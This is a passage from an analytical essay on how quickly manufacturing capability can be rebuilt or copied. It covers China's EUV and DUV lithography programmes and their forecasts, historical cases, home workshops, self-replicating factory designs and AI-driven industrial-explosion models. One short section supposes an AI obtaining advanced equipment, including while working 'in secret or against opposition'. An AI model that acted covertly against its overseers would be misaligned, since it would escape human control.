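A team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to two people with knowledge of the project cited in Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team had failed to match that size, so it made the prototype many times larger to get more power. The prototype produces EUV light, but according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from the technology news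 site Tom's Hardware, it had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

The team built much of the prototype from foreign parts. It salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The machine lags behind ASML's largely because the researchers have struggled to get optics as good as Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun fed the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

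In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup founded two years earlier, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese and that the company expects to need three to five more years to commercialise it. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. A 15-watt source would print seven or eight an hour if speed is proportional to power and the startup measures its power at the same point in the machine. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names output power and long-term stability as the main remaining problems, both of which also held up ASML.

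Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China may be publicizing its EUV progress to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He adds that a Korean maker of light sources for inspection equipment could truthfully describe its own work in equally impressive terms, though that work has little bearing on commercial chip production. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the Chinese effort, confirmed in October that EUV development was under way but gave no timetable.

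### What the hired engineers knew

Engineers who have spent years building a machine have tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that comes from practice. To hire people with this knowledge, China began in 2019 to offer chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML. One arrived to find a false name on his identity card and former colleagues also working there under aliases.

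Reuters' sources, who were inside the project, said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. Nobody has tested that opinion by trying to build the prototype without them, but a small survey gives it some support. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, asked seven semiconductor experts what China most lacked for making chip equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

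Hired engineers can only bring what they know. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, so its former employees probably know much less about polishing them than about assembling and running the machine. This may help explain why the optics are the prototype's weakest part. Hiring an expert doesn't guarantee a solution even to a problem the expert knows well. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's light source technology, now heads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. His source turns 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into useful light, but a commercial one needs about 5.5 per cent.

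The project also tries to acquire tacit knowledge without a teacher. About a hundred recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. This can teach the graduates how the parts fit and in what order to assemble them, but it is less likely to teach them how Zeiss polished a mirror, because the finished surface shows little of how it was made.

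### DUV machines go into production

China's DUV programme is further along. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion machines, which have water under the lens. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna, founded in 2023, which had absorbed teams from two older lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so those targets are less than 4 per cent and about 15 per cent of ASML's 2025 output.

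Reports differ on whether the first five machines have been delivered. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that they had been delivered by 30 July, while other reports that week expected deliveries later in the year. Either way, the machines were only starting their tests in chip factories. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment. ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers an hour and aligns successive layers to within 2.5 nanometres.

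Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) adds that late deliveries from local suppliers slowed production. A lithography machine is also useless by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) describes three other things it needs:

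- A coater track, the machine that spreads, bakes and develops the resist. Tokyo Electron held 89 per cent of this market in 2022. The leading Chinese maker can serve "28-nanometre" production, the level that Aishengna's machine can reach in a single exposure.
- Photoresist. Chinese firms supply less than 1 per cent of the kind used for immersion. One of them passed a customer's tests in 2020 and was still selling very little in 2024.
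- A laser. Three foreign-owned firms have more than 80 per cent of the market. A Beijing company has a prototype suited to machines a few generations older.

SMEE's history shows that access to public knowledge doesn't guarantee a late starter's success. The state set it up in 2002 to build DUV machines, which others had been selling for over a decade. It finished a prototype for "90-nanometre" chips in 2011 but has sold almost none. Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, had an immersion machine under test at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, by September 2025. Both firms could read the same papers. Yuliangsheng's engineers reportedly came from Huawei, but demand probably explains at least as much of the difference. Chipmakers that could buy from ASML had no reason to risk a batch of wafers on SMEE's machine, until export controls gave them a reason to try Chinese equipment.

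### A forecast from ASML's own history

In June 2026 Low, Turner and Dean published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. They estimated when Chinese machines would enter large-scale commercial use, not when the first prototypes or chips would appear. For DUV, this means making "7-nanometre" chips by exposing some layers several times. For EUV, it means making "5-nanometre" chips or better.

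Both of their methods use the same arithmetic:

China's finishing date = China's starting date + time the pioneers took

The industry-level method counts from when each side first took up the technology. The product-level method matches China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed from that point. Each method gives a range because the right dates are debatable.

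| Goal | Method | Time the pioneers took | China's starting date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm machine | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015, national plan names EUV as a goal | 2038 |
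| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2021, Huawei takes a central role | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2039 |

The calculation assumes that China will take exactly as long as the pioneers did, so it leaves out a latecomer's advantage of already knowing the answer. The forecasters treat the results as starting points, to be adjusted for all the ways China's position differs. The ranges are also narrower than the real uncertainty, because they reflect only disagreement about dates and, for EUV, are based on a single company.

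Matching the Shenzhen prototype to an earlier ASML machine is also difficult, and each year of error in the match shifts the forecast by a year. The forecast treats the prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, and its earliest EUV date, 2037, assumes the prototype is at the 2008 level. That seems generous, because a research centre in New York State made full-sized test chips with one of those machines in 2008, while the Chinese team had a finished machine in 2025 and expects its first chips three to five years later. So 2037 may be too early, even by the forecast's own method.

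### Faster and slower forecasts

Some forecasters expect much faster progress. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that in September the bank UBS forecast high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years but no EUV machines for at least a decade. Ahn, quoted in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume manufacturing is unlikely in the same period. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

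| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | – | First working chips around 2030 |
| Patel | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of machines, 2028–2031 | Not before about 2036 |
| Ahn | – | High-volume manufacturing unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm chip production, 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm chip production, 2037–2044 |

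These forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because the early dates are mostly for easier goals. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and factories could still be waiting for commercial machines in 2040. UBS puts China roughly where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML released the NXT:1950i, the first of its main line of immersion machines, five years later, so even UBS's fairly optimistic DUV forecast seems to assume a pace close to ASML's own.

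The start of DUV production changes the June forecast only slightly. When the forecast came out, Yuliangsheng was reportedly aiming for mass production in 2027, with a machine that the forecasters compared to the NXT:1950i of 2009. If Aishengna's machine is as good as the NXT:1950i, China reached the 2009 level in 2026. The product-level method then gives 2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032 and 2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035, each one year earlier than before.

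That condition may well not be met. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), stresses how hard it is to build commercially viable machines of this kind that run around the clock for a year. Chipmakers' agreement to test the machines is a better sign than the production figures. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity in China have had to get at least half the equipment for it from domestic makers, so the lack of customers that made SMEE's machine fail should be less of a problem.

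In November SMEE showed new machines and said that more than 90 per cent of the key components in those for chip factories were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure is hard to judge without knowing what the other components are. If they include the lens or the laser, the machines still depend on foreign suppliers for their hardest parts. None of the DUV news bears directly on EUV, where the mirrors and the light source remain the obstacles.

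### Which steps copying skips

EUV's development began with about fifteen years of physics research, most of which a late starter can skip. China already knows that multilayer mirrors work, that tin is better than xenon, and that each tin droplet needs two laser pulses. It also does not have to fund X-ray or electron projection lithography in case EUV fails.

ASML's first demonstration machines came 22 years after Kinoshita started thinking about the idea. The Shenzhen prototype came six years after China's recruiting drive began, or ten years after the 2015 plan. Even allowing for the prototype's salvaged parts and cruder optics, existing knowledge and hired engineers seem to have at least halved the time to a first machine.

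AI Futures Project lists further reasons why China might beat ASML's pace. China can steal trade secrets, and it has hacked ASML several times. It also owns many DUV machines that it can take apart. AI could help with the software and simulations. China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion to spend in its current phase, with lithography as one explicit target. That is more than eight times what ASML spent on research and development in 2025, though the fund has to support the whole chip industry. Weak demand caused part of ASML's delay, whereas Chinese firms already want more AI chips than they can get and might buy over a hundred EUV machines a year.

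A different light source could shorten the route further. A group at Tsinghua University has proposed making EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets. The accelerator's ring would be 100 to 150 metres around. The forecasters are rightly sceptical, since much work would remain between producing the light and printing chips with it.

Copying saves much less time in developing suppliers. Zeiss and the laser maker TRUMPF were already among the best in the world before they started on EUV, but many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university laboratories and have sold little commercially. Each supplier has to learn to make its part thousands of times to the same standard. They can work in parallel, so the slowest one determines when the machine is ready. If a finished Chinese EUV machine needed Japanese photoresist, it would still be unusable whenever Japan stopped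 selling the resist.

Testing in factories is also hard to skip. ASML improved its machines by working with TSMC, Samsung and Intel on real wafers, and a manager at TSMC described TSMC and ASML as "one team". When a wafer is bad, the chipmaker has to work out whether the lithography machine or one of the hundreds of other steps caused the problem. Chinese chipmakers have less experience doing this at the most advanced level and get fewer good wafers to learn from, and export controls limit the other equipment they need for the tests.

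### Japan and the Soviet Union

Japan's machine tool industry is a successful older example. In the early 1950s the government paid part of the cost of importing foreign machine tools, and a 1956 law gave domestic makers cheap loans. The makers bought dozens of licences from American and European firms, which supplied drawings and technical help. In 1952 MIT demonstrated a milling machine controlled by punched tape. Fujitsu had a working control of this kind by 1956, and in 1958 the toolmaker Makino showed a milling machine that used one.

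The Japanese firms had therefore taken about six years to reproduce the idea. But Japan did not pass the United States as the world's largest producer of machine tools until 1982. By then its firms were doing well with cheap, reliable computer-controlled machines for small workshops, a market that American makers had neglected. They took about thirty years to get ahead, even though they had started with a pre-war industry and had help from the firms they were copying.

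The Soviet Union mostly bought finished machines. In 1972 the United States allowed a Vermont company, Bryant Chucking Grinder, to sell the Soviets 164 machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, after stopping a smaller order in 1961. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan illegally sold a Leningrad shipyard eight large milling machines for ship propellers, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. American officials blamed the first sale for more accurate Soviet missiles and the second for quieter submarines. Both claims are disputed. Soviet submarines, for example, were already getting quieter before the milling machines arrived.

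The Soviet Union could make better bearings or propellers with a machine it bought abroad, but the purchase did not enable it to build the next machine. It had one of the largest machine tool industries in the world and still had to import the most accurate tools. Chinese chipmakers were in a similar position while they could rely on ASML for lithography machines.

### How a country differs from a new mind

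China's main difficulty is that it has to develop its own EUV mirrors, which Zeiss makes but supplies only to ASML, along with lasers and resists that others already sell. An AI might not have this difficulty, because with the consent of existing firms it could order these things. It could obtain an EUV machine without a new generation of manufacturing if it had the money and a place in ASML's queue. An AI that had to work in secret or against opposition would be in a position more like China's.

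If the AI wanted an instrument that does not yet exist, it would lack China's biggest advantages: second-hand parts to dismantle, retired engineers to hire, and advance knowledge of which of six possible light sources would work. China's experience is weak evidence of how quickly a very capable mind could find the right light source, but better evidence about the later work with suppliers and factories.

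That work is a short climb by the definition used earlier. China already had ASML's DUV machines and could buy chips when it began, so its EUV machine is about one generation away, with the mirrors, light source and resist developing in parallel. If the product-level forecast is right, this one generation will take thousands of engineers about twenty years from the start of the recruiting drive, even though they knew from the first day what they were trying to build.

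Those engineers cannot easily pool what they learn because the project keeps its teams apart for secrecy, and few people at Huawei know what the other teams are doing. Copies of one AI could share whatever any of them learned, but they would first need sensors and hands, or people willing to take measurements and handle equipment for them.

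## Workshops and economies that copy themselves

China could draw on most of modern industry when it began building lithography machines. A few hobbyists have started with much less, making machine tools or chips at home from scrap and second-hand equipment. All of them bought some things, and what they bought is a good guide to what a small workshop can't make for itself.

### A machine shop from scrap

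The American hobbyist David Gingery wrote seven short books on building a machine shop at home, which his publisher sells as the *Complete Metal Working Shop From Scrap Series Set*. The first describes a foundry in a bucket, which *Build Your Own Metal Working Shop Series* says is made from a metal pail lined with sand and fire clay, a bag of charcoal, and a hair dryer or old vacuum cleaner to blow air on the fire. The builder melts scrap aluminium in it, casts the frame of a lathe and finishes the frame by hand. The builder then makes a shaper (which planes metal flat with a tool that slides back and forth), a milling machine, a drill press, a dividing head for cutting gears, and a machine for bending sheet metal. Make's *All Hail Dave Gingery* points out that the builder needs the earlier tools to make the later ones.

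A bookseller's description of Gingery's *Build Your Own Metal Lathe* says that the lathe requires no other machine tools and that its two prototypes cost less than $50 each. The only precision instrument is a feeler gauge, a set of steel strips of known thickness. The lathe takes work up to 12 inches (30 centimetres) long and supposedly achieves a precision of a thousandth of an inch (25 micrometres), though a bookseller has reason to overstate this. That precision would roughly match that of the lathes of Rowland's day.

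Builders of Gingery's lathe get a good deal of accuracy from inexpensive parts and factory-made tools. Gingery's *The Metal Lathe* calls for common hardware, and Instructables' *Build Your Own (metalworking) Lathe* adds a motor. A builder called fenn, in *lathe construction costs*, lists cheap sand and clay but assumes that the reader already owns drill bits and a complete woodworking shop. The drill bits are harder than the metal they cut, factory-made screws have even threads, and a feeler gauge lets the builder measure gaps in standard inches.

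The books cover perhaps three or four manufacturing generations for someone who starts with hand tools. One patient person can complete them all, but few try. Make's *Gingery-style homemade metal lathe builds* jokes that you would be lucky to find one owner of the books in a thousand who had started on the lathe.

### Chips from a garage

In 2016 Sam Zeloof seems to have had no chipmaking equipment in his family's garage in New Jersey. Two years later, while still at school, he became the first hobbyist to make an integrated circuit by lithography, according to Hackaday's *Of Roach Killer and Rust Remover* (2018). His first chip, the Z1, was an amplifier with six transistors. The process used four masks and took him 66 steps and twelve hours, according to Hackaday's *More Details on That First Home-Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018).

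By his last year at university, Zeloof had made the Z2, a chip with 100 transistors. *Second IC* compares its 10-micrometre technology with that of Intel's first processor, which had about 2,200 transistors. Zeloof made 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon, spread over twelve chips. An EUV machine prints lines about 800 times narrower than the Z2's.

Of the 15 chips he had made by then, he knew that at least one worked completely and at least two others were about 80 per cent functional. If exactly one in 15 works and transistors fail independently, about 1 transistor in 37 fails. For the same share of 2,200-transistor processors to work, he would have to cut the failure rate to about 1 in 800.

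Zeloof's most important purchase was probably the silicon. He bought 25 wafers on eBay for $45 that a factory had already coated with 10 nanometres of silicon dioxide and 300 nanometres of polycrystalline silicon. Depositing the polycrystalline silicon himself would normally have required silane, a toxic and explosive gas. The oxide layer is a thousand times thinner than his transistors' features are wide, so the factory had already produced the most exacting dimension in the chip.

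He also bought most of his large equipment on eBay, including a vacuum pump, a furnace and microscopes. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, says some of it came from obsolete chip factories. He could get hydrofluoric acid from rust remover, but no supplier would ship photoresist to a private address. He spent about two weeks trying to make a 1950s type of resist and left the project unfinished.

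### A workshop in a metal shed

Carl Feynman, an engineer, has designed a workshop that would build copies of itself. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, he describes the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs roughly 50 kilograms. An AI in a distant data centre runs it and occasionally asks a person for help. It contains:

- a robot 30 centimetres tall with two arms and a mobile base
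- a computer-controlled lathe and mill, and a tool grinder that can also make ball bearings
- attachments for winding motors, rolling screw threads and cutting gears
- machines for drawing wire and rolling sheet metal, a small press and an oven for hardening steel
- precision hand tools.

All of these are about a fifth of normal size, so a full-sized version would weigh 5³, or 125, times as much, or about 6 tonnes.

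To start a copy, someone feeds in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. The robot builds a second shed against the first and spends about a month filling it with machines.

Feynman starts his estimate of the copying time with the price of a full-sized machine shop. He subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which comes to about a year of one machinist's work. This should be too high, since the price also includes transport, marketing and profit. A professional machinist he asked gave a similar figure. He then makes three adjustments:

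- Size: a tool moving at normal speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time.
- Working hours: the Autofac never rests, so it works about four times as many hours as a person.
- Clumsiness: the robot takes twice as long as a person over the same task.

copying time = 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

If Autofacs doubled in number ten times a year, one would become about a thousand after one year and a billion after three. Feynman proposes putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they would build windmills and steel mills for themselves.

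The adjustment for size depends most on accuracy. Feynman argues that small machines keep the same accuracy, which seems right in proportion to their size. But a bearing that can tolerate an error of 5 micrometres at full size can tolerate only 1 micrometre at one-fifth scale. Bending and thermal expansion shrink with the machine, but grit, surface roughness and the bluntness of a cutting edge do not, so some parts would be harder to make.

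### What the Autofac would still import

A self-copying workshop's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. By weight, the Autofac's inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and electronics. Once the Autofacs had steel and electricity, Feynman would supply each new one with a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, so the packs for a billion Autofacs would weigh a million tonnes.

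Measuring closure by weight makes it look easier than it is, because the lightest parts are often the hardest to make. One reader of the essay objected that a lathe and mill can't easily make the dies for drawing wire, and that a workshop that made everything would also need furnace linings, circuit boards, chips, and the chemistry for plastics and lubricants. Each of these needs further equipment. The reader estimated that designing a system to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, not counting the work needed to close those gaps.

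Another reader guessed that making most of a machine shop by hand would take five years, compared with Feynman's one. With the same adjustments, an Autofac would need six months to copy itself, and three years of copying would produce 64 of them instead of a billion. Neither the one-year nor the five-year estimate comes from a trial. Timing a machinist who builds a single small lathe could improve both.

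The need for human help could also limit growth. Feynman hopes that people will have to solve each difficult problem only once, after which every Autofac can use the solution. But if the number of machines doubles every five weeks, the rate at which each one gets stuck has to halve just as fast, or the helpers will fall behind. Feynman admits he can't prove that the rate will fall that quickly.

Another objection was that copies might be less accurate than the machines that made them. A reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as good as the one it used, about 0.8 millimetres wide and accurate to within a ten-thousandth of an inch (2.5 micrometres). If errors grew by 10 per cent with each generation of copies, they would double after seven generations and increase 17-fold after thirty, which Feynman's plan would reach in three years.

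He replied that toolmakers had solved this problem between 1750 and 1840, and that the robot could restore lost accuracy in every generation by lapping (rubbing surfaces together with abrasive), as in the three-plate method. He had forgotten to include abrasive powder in the supplies, so he added it. The reply is convincing for ordinary machine tools, since Whitworth was working to a ten-thousandth of an inch with solid gauges in the 1850s. But restoring lost accuracy only prevents decline, so after thirty generations an Autofac would be no more accurate than the first.

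### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that floats in a "sea" of spare parts and assembles them into a copy of itself. He was interested in the logic of copying, so he assumed the parts were already made. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer 1980 study, gives the more extreme example of a robot that could "reproduce" very easily because it only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

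The NASA team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year, using lunar soil as its raw material. The attraction was that manufacturing capacity would grow with each round of copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an earlier calculation for making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that did not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the number of plants doubled every year for ten years, the resulting thousand plants could finish the job in about six more years.

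An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, describes how the factory could make its parts. If parts average 0.1 kilograms each, 100 tons is a million parts. A robot would carve or press plaster moulds for about a hundred parts at a time, with 52 minutes for each batch, or 30 seconds a part. Lasers would finish the 10 per cent of parts that needed more work. Two other processes would make metal sheet and insulating fibre. Electronics would require a separate plant weighing 7 tons.

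The team argued that closure, the factory's ability to make all its own parts, was plausible, based on a general list of common parts such as bolts, pulleys, springs and pipes. They did not prove it, because listing every part and showing how to make it would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system.

That argument is weakest for parts that must be accurate. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, and laser cutting to about 10 micrometres per centimetre. On a part 3 centimetres long, the laser's error would be 30 micrometres, which is fine for a bracket but much too large for a ball bearing. One of the team's design rules is to specify no more accuracy than a part needs. The rule is sensible for a factory that has to copy itself, but it leaves little reason to make the factory more accurate.

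The factory's lasers need accurate mirrors, which a laser probably could not cut. Carbon dioxide lasers emit light at about 10.6 micrometres, so by the rule used earlier for lithography mirrors, the surface should be accurate to about 0.4 micrometres. Laser cutting is accurate to 10 micrometres per centimetre, which is 25 times too coarse for a mirror a centimetre wide. Grinding two surfaces together, as telescope makers do, would work better.

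A separate workshop held the same year was more optimistic. It proposed an installation of only 37 tons whose machine shop would build a second set of equipment in 90 days, according to the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980).

### Six generations of lunar industry

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016; first published in 2013), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues propose starting lunar industry with 7.7 tonnes of advanced equipment instead of a complete factory. This equipment could not copy itself, but it would make cruder machines from lunar soil, and those would make better ones. Within a few decades, lunar industry would repeat the progress that industry on Earth made between the 1700s and the 2000s.

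| Generation | New abilities | Weight compared with equipment from Earth | Target share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | 1 | None (the whole set comes from Earth) |
| 2.0 | None, but greater output | 2.5 times | None |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber | 2.5 times | A few simple components |
| 3.0 | More chemicals, circuit boards | 1.5 times | 90% |
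| 4.0 | Advanced materials, lithography machines | 1 | 95% |
| 5.0 | Chips | 1 | 99% |
| 6.0 | Everything the industry needs | 1 | 100% |

The second generation is worse than the first because its makers have only poor "mongrel" alloys, so its parts must be thicker and heavier. Later generations improve the materials before making chips. People on Earth would operate the robots remotely at first and gradually hand over control.

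Each generation lasts two years in the main version of the model. Running every machine at full speed would require 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth and would end with as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry and 100,000 humanoid robots. Running them at half speed would require 12 tonnes but would end with only 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots.

Metzger and colleagues are unusual in showing why the last few per cent of closure matters. If a lunar industry never made its own chips, the weight of chips it imported would grow as fast as the industry, and within a few decades they would cost too much to launch, but a workshop that stays small can import its chips indefinitely.

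The model also counts rounds of new ability instead of copies, which is unusual and makes it the closest of these studies to a count of manufacturing generations. But the researchers assume that each generation takes two years, and they check this mainly against how fast machines can produce parts by weight. With the 3D printers of the time, which made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, each generation would take up to ten years, so they assume faster printers or casting. They allow no extra time to get a finished machine working, which EUV machines needed for much of the 2010s.

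The hardest step is building the lithography machine. Metzger and colleagues expect future robots to build one on the Moon as easily as people build one on Earth, but that is difficult even on Earth, where ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. A single EUV machine weighs 180 tonnes, more than the whole lunar industry in the half-speed case. The researchers want only basic machines at first, perhaps closer to Zeloof's equipment, but even he needed a factory to coat his wafers. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), describes a nearby lunar outpost as highly desirable while the industry grows.

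### From workshops to whole economies

Feynman remarks that the entire economy is the smallest system that can really copy itself. Several forecasters have therefore asked how fast an economy could double if AI and robots did all the work.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be about three times better run, and about twice as many people would do manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines do the building, and the number of machines could double in days or weeks. They base this doubling time on biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

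They estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so manufacturers could produce as much as they own in roughly two years. Working around the clock under better management might shorten this to a year or less. They also compare the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, with the $240,000 of work it might do in a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, or in about a year including the cost of new factories. Their final estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in an appendix.

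Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings occur before growth meets some physical limit, they take less than six years in total.

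This acceleration rests on experience curves, which describe how costs have fallen as production has grown. Costs fell partly because people invented better machines, so the curves include the effect of new manufacturing generations. But they don't show how many generations there were, or how long the next one will take when production grows much faster than it did in the past.

### Binder's input-output calculation

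*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

An economy grows fastest when it reinvests everything it makes. All output then goes into materials, replacements for worn-out equipment, or new capacity:

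x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output, A lists the materials and services the industries use up, D lists the replacements, B lists the equipment and buildings they need, and g is the growth rate. The calculation finds the mix of industries that gives the largest g.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents for expansion, so the growth rate g is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63 a year. The doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 1.1 years.

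The real tables give a similar answer. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one by one, using a version with 398 industries:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
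| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption of about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots and computers have little effect on the doubling time because they are a small part of what the economy has to build, but energy matters more. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that factories powered by solar panels would double more slowly, and Binder's figures support this. Before he adds delays, switching to solar panels and batteries lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 for factories running day and night.

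Today's economy could not start growing at this speed, because it makes too few of the goods used to make other goods. Machinery accounts for 1.1 per cent of American output, but for 17.1 per cent in the mix of output that grows fastest. Binder notes that machine tools would also be scarce at first. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again.

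Binder's one-year estimate and Feynman's five-week estimate differ less than they seem to. In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Feynman wrote that his own estimate also began at about a year, for a full-sized shop with human staff, and that making everything smaller shortened it the most. His Autofac also gets its steel castings and electronics from outside, while Binder's economy has to build the steel mills and chip factories too. Binder's figure therefore seems the better guide to how fast a complete industry could copy itself.

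### More machines or better machines

Copying at Binder's rate for ten years would produce roughly a thousand times as many machines of every kind. If lithography machines kept pace, factories would make tens of thousands of new ones a year, but these would print lines no finer than today's. A chip or telescope that needed a mirror ten times more accurate than Zeiss can make would be no closer to being built, because none of the new machines could make that mirror either.

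The generations in these models are mostly copy generations. Gingery, Zeloof, and Metzger and colleagues come closer to counting manufacturing generations, but someone had already reached each level of accuracy they needed and published the method. Neither kind of evidence helps much in estimating how long it takes to reach an accuracy that nobody has achieved.

The two goals can conflict. In the third part of the series, Binder considers what happens if robots make labour so cheap that factories can choose any production method used since 1947. Many choose old methods that need less machinery. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people for each tonne of steel but needed less machinery. With cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and better management as well, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Much of the technology in the economy that copies itself fastest is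 therefore several decades old, although that economy still needs modern robots and chips.

Industry averages also hide the most accurate work. An economy makes millions of products, so even when it is divided into 402 industries, each figure combines good and mediocre ones. A company that makes the world's best mirrors, and takes a year over each set, would barely affect its industry's growth rate, but it could delay every instrument that needs those mirrors.

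More machines help with development because people can run more trials at once. Ten identical ruling engines could have made Harrison's 70 test gratings in a tenth of the time, but only if his team had known at the start what to change in each. In practice, the result of one test determines what is worth trying next. Extra engines would have saved much of the waiting within each round of tests, but the team would still have had to run the rounds one after another.

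Binder thinks that within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and transform production further. His tables can't show how soon this would happen, because they contain only methods people have already used.

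## What greater intelligence could shorten

Between rounds of tests, engineers have to work out what went wrong, choose a change and draw it. An AI that thought a thousand times faster could do this almost at once, but it would still have to wait, as the engineers do, for the new part to be made and tested.

### Four kinds of work

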